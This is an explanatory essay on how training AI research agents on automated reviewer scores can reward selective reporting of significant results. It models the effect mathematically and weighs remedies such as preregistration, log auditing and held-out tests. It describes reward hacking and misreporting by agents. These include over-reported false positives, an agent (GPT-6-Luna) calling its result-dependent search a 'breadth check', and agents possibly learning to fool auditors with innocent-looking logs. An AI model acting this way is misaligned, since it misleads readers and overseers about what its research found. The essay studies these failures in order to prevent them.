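Some developers train research agents directly on a reviewer's ratings of the agents' papers. An agent in training gets a score for every paper it writes, and each score shifts what it is likely to write next, whereas a human author has to work out what reviewers like from a few decisions spread over years.

*CycleResearcher* (2024) describes two language models trained this way. CycleReviewer learned to imitate human reviewers' scores for papers, and CycleResearcher writes manuscripts and receives CycleReviewer's scores as its reward. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of automated reviewing, also covers later systems such as ReviewRL, which use similar training to improve the reviewer itself. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, reports that other research systems use automated review to select or refine a language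 model's output without changing the model.

An agent trained on one reviewer might learn little beyond that reviewer's quirks. To check for this, CycleResearcher trained a second reviewer using a different language model and a separate set of reviews. Its average score for the agent's papers differed from the original reviewer's by only 0.14 points, and its acceptance rate by 2.42 percentage points. The paper takes this as a sign that the agent learned genuine research skills, but says the slight drop needs more investigation.

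The check can detect a quirk that only one reviewer has. But both learned from human reviews, so if human reviewers mark down null results, both may do the same, and their scores would still agree.

### Learning what scores well

Under Senn's P hypothesis, authors submit the papers most likely to be accepted. Training an agent on review scores pushes it to do the same, even if no one intends that. If reviewers give slightly higher scores to papers with significant results, the agent will learn to write more of them.

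It is uncertain how strongly AI reviewers prefer positive results. Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that AI reviewers trained on a mostly positive literature may be bad at recognising flawed work, but calls this untested. Chauhan assumes that automated evaluators favour fluent, positive and novel claims by 20%, a figure loosely based on AI judges' known preferences for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first.

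The evidence about human reviewers is better, and it matters because CycleReviewer imitates them. In Emerson and colleagues' experiment, orthopaedic reviewers recommended the positive version of a fabricated trial 1.22 times as often as the null version. A model that accurately predicted those reviewers' scores would reproduce that preference.

A venue can also favor null results over significant ones. Luo and colleagues mention that a paper from The AI Scientist v2, one of the two systems they tested, passed peer review at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The workshop invited negative results. One acceptance there is little evidence of how the same paper would have fared elsewhere, but it does show that null results are not always a handicap for an agent. An agent trained on scores from such a workshop might learn to leave out its significant results, which would also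 mislead readers.

### An illustration with 20 results

A simple model shows how much a small preference could matter. The numbers below are an illustration and not estimates of any real system.

Suppose an agent has k results of equal quality, m of them significant, and writes a paper about one. Before training, it is w times as likely to pick a given significant result as a given null one. Reviewers add b points to a paper's score if its result is significant.

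Developers usually don't let an agent chase scores without limit, because it may drift into writing strange text that happens to please the reviewer. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the standard version, training maximises

average score − t × (distance from the starting model)

where t is the strength of the penalty, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The best the agent can do is to multiply its starting probability for each choice by exp(score/t), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Since all the results are equally good, their scores differ only by b, and the odds of reporting a significant one are

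m / (k − m) × w × exp(b/t)

The first factor is what a random choice would give. The second is the starting model's leaning, and the third is what training adds.

The table gives the probability that the agent reports the only significant result out of 20. The last column gives its overall probability of reporting a false positive when none of the 20 effects is real and the number of significant results depends on chance.

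| Starting leaning, w | Preference over penalty, b/t | One result in 20 is significant | None of 20 effects is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 12% |
| 1 | 3 | 51% | 38% |
| 1 | 5 | 89% | 59% |
| 4 | 0 | 17% | 16% |

The last column can't exceed 64%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses is significant. An agent that could also try subgroups and alternative models, as GPT-6-Luna apparently did, would have more than 20 results to choose from, so the ceiling would be higher.

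The percentage depends on the ratio of b to t, not on b alone. The economists surveyed by Chopra and colleagues rated studies with significant results 0.37 standard deviations higher in quality. If an AI reviewer had the same preference, and its scores were measured in standard deviations, a penalty strength of 0.37 would give the 12.5% in the second row. Lowering the penalty strength to 0.07 would give 89% with the same reviewer.

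Picking the best of several finished drafts has a weaker effect. Suppose a system writes a paper on each of the 20 results and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores vary for reasons unrelated to the result, and the significant paper gets an extra 0.37 standard deviations, it would be chosen about 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. Random variation mostly outweighs a preference of this size in a single selection. Over many rounds of training, the variation averages out and the effect of the preference accumulates.

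The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the results are equally good, that the agent reports exactly one, and that the agent can't make a null result significant by reanalysing it. It also assumes that reviewers add the same bonus every time and know nothing about the other 19 results, and that training reaches its optimum, which real training may not. If quality varied and w were 1, the agent would be as likely to report a null result that reviewers rated b points better as a significant one, so the null papers it did write would tend to be its best. Senn expected human authors to behave in the same way.

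### What the starting model brings

The value of w for real agents is unknown. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated trials, agents reported too many positive findings even with no reviewer involved, but they had been asked for something compelling. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) used neutral instructions, and agents still reported that a forecast beat its benchmark in 16–44% of samples in which nothing was predictable, compared with 8% for a conventional test corrected for multiple comparisons.

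Poor statistics could produce some of these false positives without any preference for significant results, so the rates cannot be converted directly into w. When the instructions named a significance level, the agents made fewer false claims but also missed more real effects, which suggests they had partly just become more cautious.

Chauhan traces the leaning to the literature that models are trained on. The paper defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, it puts these at 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. The gap then supposedly widens when an AI system retrieves papers, when it writes, and when an automated evaluator judges the result. Multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 for these three steps give a combined factor of about 2.18.

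But the multipliers are assumptions. Chauhan calls them first-order estimates, not direct measurements, and based the first partly on the TESS audit, which studied human authors, not search engines. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so their product can't be below 1. A system that deliberately searched for failed replications should have a retrieval multiplier below 1, but the definition rules that out.

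The idea that models absorb the literature's bias is still plausible. In the reward model above, retrieval and writing would mostly affect w, while the evaluator would affect b. An experiment that measured w and b separately would be far more useful than one that produced a single figure for the whole process.

### The reviewer's preference and the agent's choice

In the earlier bookkeeping, the trained agent's null results are lost at write-up, before any reviewer could reject them. Yet when w = 1, the reviewer's preference causes the whole excess of positive results, which would disappear if developers retrained the agent with a neutral reviewer.

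Developers can train two copies of the same agent, one with a reviewer that prefers significant results and one with a reviewer that doesn't, an experiment that isn't possible with human authors. If both copies drop null results equally often, the reviewer's preference is not the cause.

Neutral reviewers would not correct a leaning the agent had before training. When b is zero, the scores don't favor any result, so the penalty keeps the agent reporting as it did before. With w at 4, it still picks the one significant result 17% of the time instead of 5%. To cancel this, reviewers would have to prefer null results by about 1.4 times t, and they would need to know w to get the amount right.

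A plan that fixes what the agent will report before it sees any results addresses both problems. If the plan names a single analysis, the agent has no other results to choose from. If the plan commits the agent to reporting all 20 results, the significant one appears next to the 19 null ones, and readers can judge it in that context. In either case, w and b no longer affect which result a reader sees from that study.

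### Hiding the results from the scorer

Developers could apply result-blind review to training by giving the scorer a manuscript with its results removed. This would bring b close to zero, but perhaps not all the way, because an agent that writes its introduction after seeing the results may reveal them through its tone or choice of hypothesis. Training would reward any hint that raised the score. Scoring the plan before the agent opens the data would be safer.

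Evidence from human research gives some reason to expect that commitments made in advance have a large effect. Lee cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of standard psychology papers had positive results, against 44% of Registered Reports. The two groups probably tested different kinds of hypotheses, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

Unlike most human authors, an agent could run the whole analysis in minutes and write the "plan" afterwards, so the people running it would have to keep the data locked until the plan was final. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) deals with a similar problem in studies that use language models to label text. Researchers can run an existing model as often as they like and adjust the prompt until the labels support their claim. Thomas and colleagues propose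 that researchers fix the prompt and the analysis, then use the first suitable model released afterwards, so that they can't tune the prompt on that model beforehand.

They tried this on two tasks in which the effect was absent. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a person's food diary had fewer calories. Prompts that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. They also preregistered a test of their method, in which six of the seven prompts that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

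Part of this protection may come just from trying again. In the diary task, Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever at least 53% of the answers for 100 pairs of days pointed to the second day. A model answering by coin flip would reach that level about 31% of the time, so around 69% of false effects would disappear on the next attempt by luck alone. The figures are therefore weak evidence that prompts tuned to one model work badly on another. This isn't a flaw in the method, since fresh data protects against p-hacking in the same way.

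### Reading the logs

Reviewers could also look at everything the agent tried, since its software can record each command it ran. Human authors may have only their memory of the analyses they discarded. Luo and colleagues built an AI auditor to look for the four kinds of fault they had tested for, including selection after seeing the results.

The auditor classified 51% of cases correctly from the paper alone, about what guessing would achieve if half the papers were faulty. It classified 74% correctly when it also had the logs and code. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults it finds with the share of its accusations that are correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research.

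The difference matters a great deal if developers build the auditor into the reward. Suppose they deduct d points from every paper that the auditor flags as selective, and that it is equally accurate for selective and honest papers. If the auditor sees only the paper, a selective paper loses 0.51d on average and an honest one loses 0.49d, a gap of 0.02d. To cancel the reviewer's preference b, d would have to be 50 times b, and almost half of all honest papers would lose that many points. If the auditor also sees the logs and code, the gap is 0.48d, so a deduction of about twice b would be enough.

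However, when an auditor's scores are part of the reward, the agent can also learn to satisfy the auditor. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) models an automated screen that authors can run on their own papers before submitting them. They can fix whatever the screen checks without improving the underlying research, and when fixes are easy enough, every paper passes. This possibility is practical because the company behind Refine, an AI referee for economics papers, announced partnerships with two leading publishers in August 2026.

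An agent trained against an auditor that reads its logs might similarly learn to write logs that look innocent. Luna called its search a "breadth check" even though its choice still depended on the results. Developers could keep one auditor out of training and use it only for occasional checks, so the agent gets no practice at satisfying it.

Simple rules are harder to get around by persuasion, but they may have gaps. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes a research system whose checks are ordinary computer code rather than a model's opinion of its own work. If a paper reports two or more p-values, the agent must state how many tests it ran and correct for that number. Otherwise, the code makes the agent keep working until it complies or runs out of steps. As described, the rule does not apply to a paper with a single p-value, so an agent that ran 20 tests and reported only the best one would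 not trigger it. Counting the tests in the log, regardless of how many the paper reports, would close that gap.

Logs also work well when combined with data the agent has not seen. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has agents search for better ways of combining economic forecasts, records the search, and tests the winners on held-out data. A chance finding that the agent picked from 20 results would have only about a 5% chance of being significant again in the held-out data. The test is valid only if these data are independent of the data the agent used and the agent doesn't get a second attempt after failing.

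### Rewarding correct inference

Another remedy replaces the reviewer's opinion with an answer that developers can check. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to test hypotheses on simulated data for which they knew the right analysis.

Miao and colleagues created 8,642 tasks, each with a question, a dataset and an answer key. The effects were null, borderline or medium, so the right answer was often that there was no significant difference. The agent first learned from worked examples by Claude Sonnet 4.6, filtered to those that reached the right conclusion. It then practised on its own and received a reward after each attempt.

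Agreement with the correct p-value makes up 90% of the reward and agreement with the correct conclusion 10%. To compare p-values, Miao and colleagues convert each one to a z-statistic, capped at 5, and calculate

exp(−|z reported − z correct|)

Suppose the correct p-value is 0.40 and the agent finds an analysis that gives 0.03. The z-statistics are 0.84 and 2.17, so the p-value part of the reward is 0.26. The conclusion is also wrong, which leaves a total reward of 0.24, compared with 1 for the right answer. An agent that reported 0.40 when the correct value was 0.03 would also get 0.24, so a significant result earns no extra reward.

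Miao and colleagues tested the trained agent, Fisher-R1, on 425 tasks based on real data from economics, biology and medicine. Its success rate was on average 21% higher in relative terms than that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest comparison they highlight, and was also higher than GPT-5.4's. One task tested whether tumours with more mutations had a higher share of cancer cells in the sample, and a few extreme values created a misleading association. GPT-5.4 detected these values but used ordinary regression anyway and reported a false discovery. Fisher-R1 used a method based on ranks and correctly found no significant association.

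This is good evidence that training can improve an agent's statistical judgement, but the tasks test a different skill from choosing honestly which results to report. Each task has only one question, so the agent never has the chance to report just one of 20 results. The tasks also come from published papers and teaching materials, where null results may be scarce.

The larger limitation is that developers know which analysis is right only in a simulation, where they created the data. In new research nobody knows, and several analyses may be defensible, so a reward for matching one of them would penalise an agent that had a good reason to choose another. Developers could train the agent on simulated questions and hope that what it learns carries over to real ones. They could also extend the tasks by giving the agent 20 outcomes and rewarding it for reporting all of them accurately.

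### Cheap null results

If reviewers score null results as highly as positive ones, an agent may be able to earn full marks too easily, by testing hypotheses that nobody believes or running experiments too small to detect anything.

The second trick would be particularly cheap. Suppose text-message reminders cut missed appointments at the dental clinic from 15% to 10%. A trial with 500 patients in each group would detect this effect about 67% of the time. A trial with 50 in each group would detect it only about 12% of the time, so nearly nine out of ten such trials would give a null result even though the reminders work. An agent rewarded per paper could run ten of these small trials for the price of one large trial.

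But a scorer can be neutral about results and still judge quality. Before seeing any data, the scorer can ask how precise the estimate will be and give the small trial a low mark. The mark would be just as low if the trial found a significant effect, and it should be, because a significant estimate from such a small trial would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

Pointless questions are harder to deal with. A very large trial could show precisely that the colour of an appointment card has no effect on tooth decay, and a score based on precision alone would reward it. Someone has to judge whether the question is worth asking, and the reviewers for Findley and colleagues' special issue often decided that a null answer would not be worth having. A scorer could ask whether either answer would change what a dentist or a researcher does. This would favour questions on which informed people disagree,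 and the agent couldn't raise its score by finding one answer rather than the other.

The objection that agents will do low-effort research also applies to scoring that prefers positive results. An agent rewarded for significance can test things that everybody already knows to be true, or run many small trials and report only the one that reaches significance by chance.

### Editors when analysis costs almost nothing

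Economists often ask authors for robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with different choices to see whether the result survives. These checks were persuasive partly because they took work. In a 2026 working paper, Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres argue that when agents make analysis easy, an editor can no longer learn much from a fixed number of favourable checks.

Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, sets out a simpler version. A hypothesis has probability π of being true. Each reasonable test favours it with probability β if it is true and α if it is false. The researcher runs n tests and submits the favourable ones, and the journal requires k of them. If A₁ and A₀ are the chances of finding at least k favourable tests when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, the probability that a qualifying paper is right is

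πA₁ / (πA₁ + (1 − π)A₀)

Suppose half of all hypotheses are true, β is 50%, α is 5%, and the journal requires three favourable tests. If researchers can run only 10 tests, 99% of qualifying papers are right. If an agent runs 100 tests, nearly every true hypothesis qualifies, but so do 88% of the false ones, and only 53% of qualifying papers are right. The three favourable tests reported in the paper look the same in both cases.

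The pseudonymous blogger dyb reports that in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, Fishman and Sekeres estimated that AI had cut the time such analysis takes by a factor of about 172. The figure compares 14 minutes for an automated reproduction with 40 hours for the fastest human reanalysis in another project, so it rests on very little data. By their calculation, a journal that used to get 50 checks would now need about 7,000 to keep the same share of false findings. They offer this to illustrate why counting checks no longer works, not as a proposal. Demanding a lower p-value doesn't solve the problem either, because it mostly makes researchers search harder.

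Sekeres suggests that editors choose the tests at random from a list fixed before anyone has seen the results. In the same example, one favourable test chosen this way makes the hypothesis 91% likely to be true, and two make it 99% likely, however many tests the agent has already run. The calculation treats the tests as independent, which Sekeres admits is unrealistic. Two analyses of the same data usually resemble each other, so a second favourable test would add less than the calculation implies.

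This would mean an agent gains much less by selecting within a study, but it can also select between studies. If a false hypothesis has a 1% chance of passing even a complete audit, an agent that tests 100 false hypotheses has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. The editor would see one thoroughly checked paper and not know about the other 99 hypotheses unless the agent's developers had logged those too.
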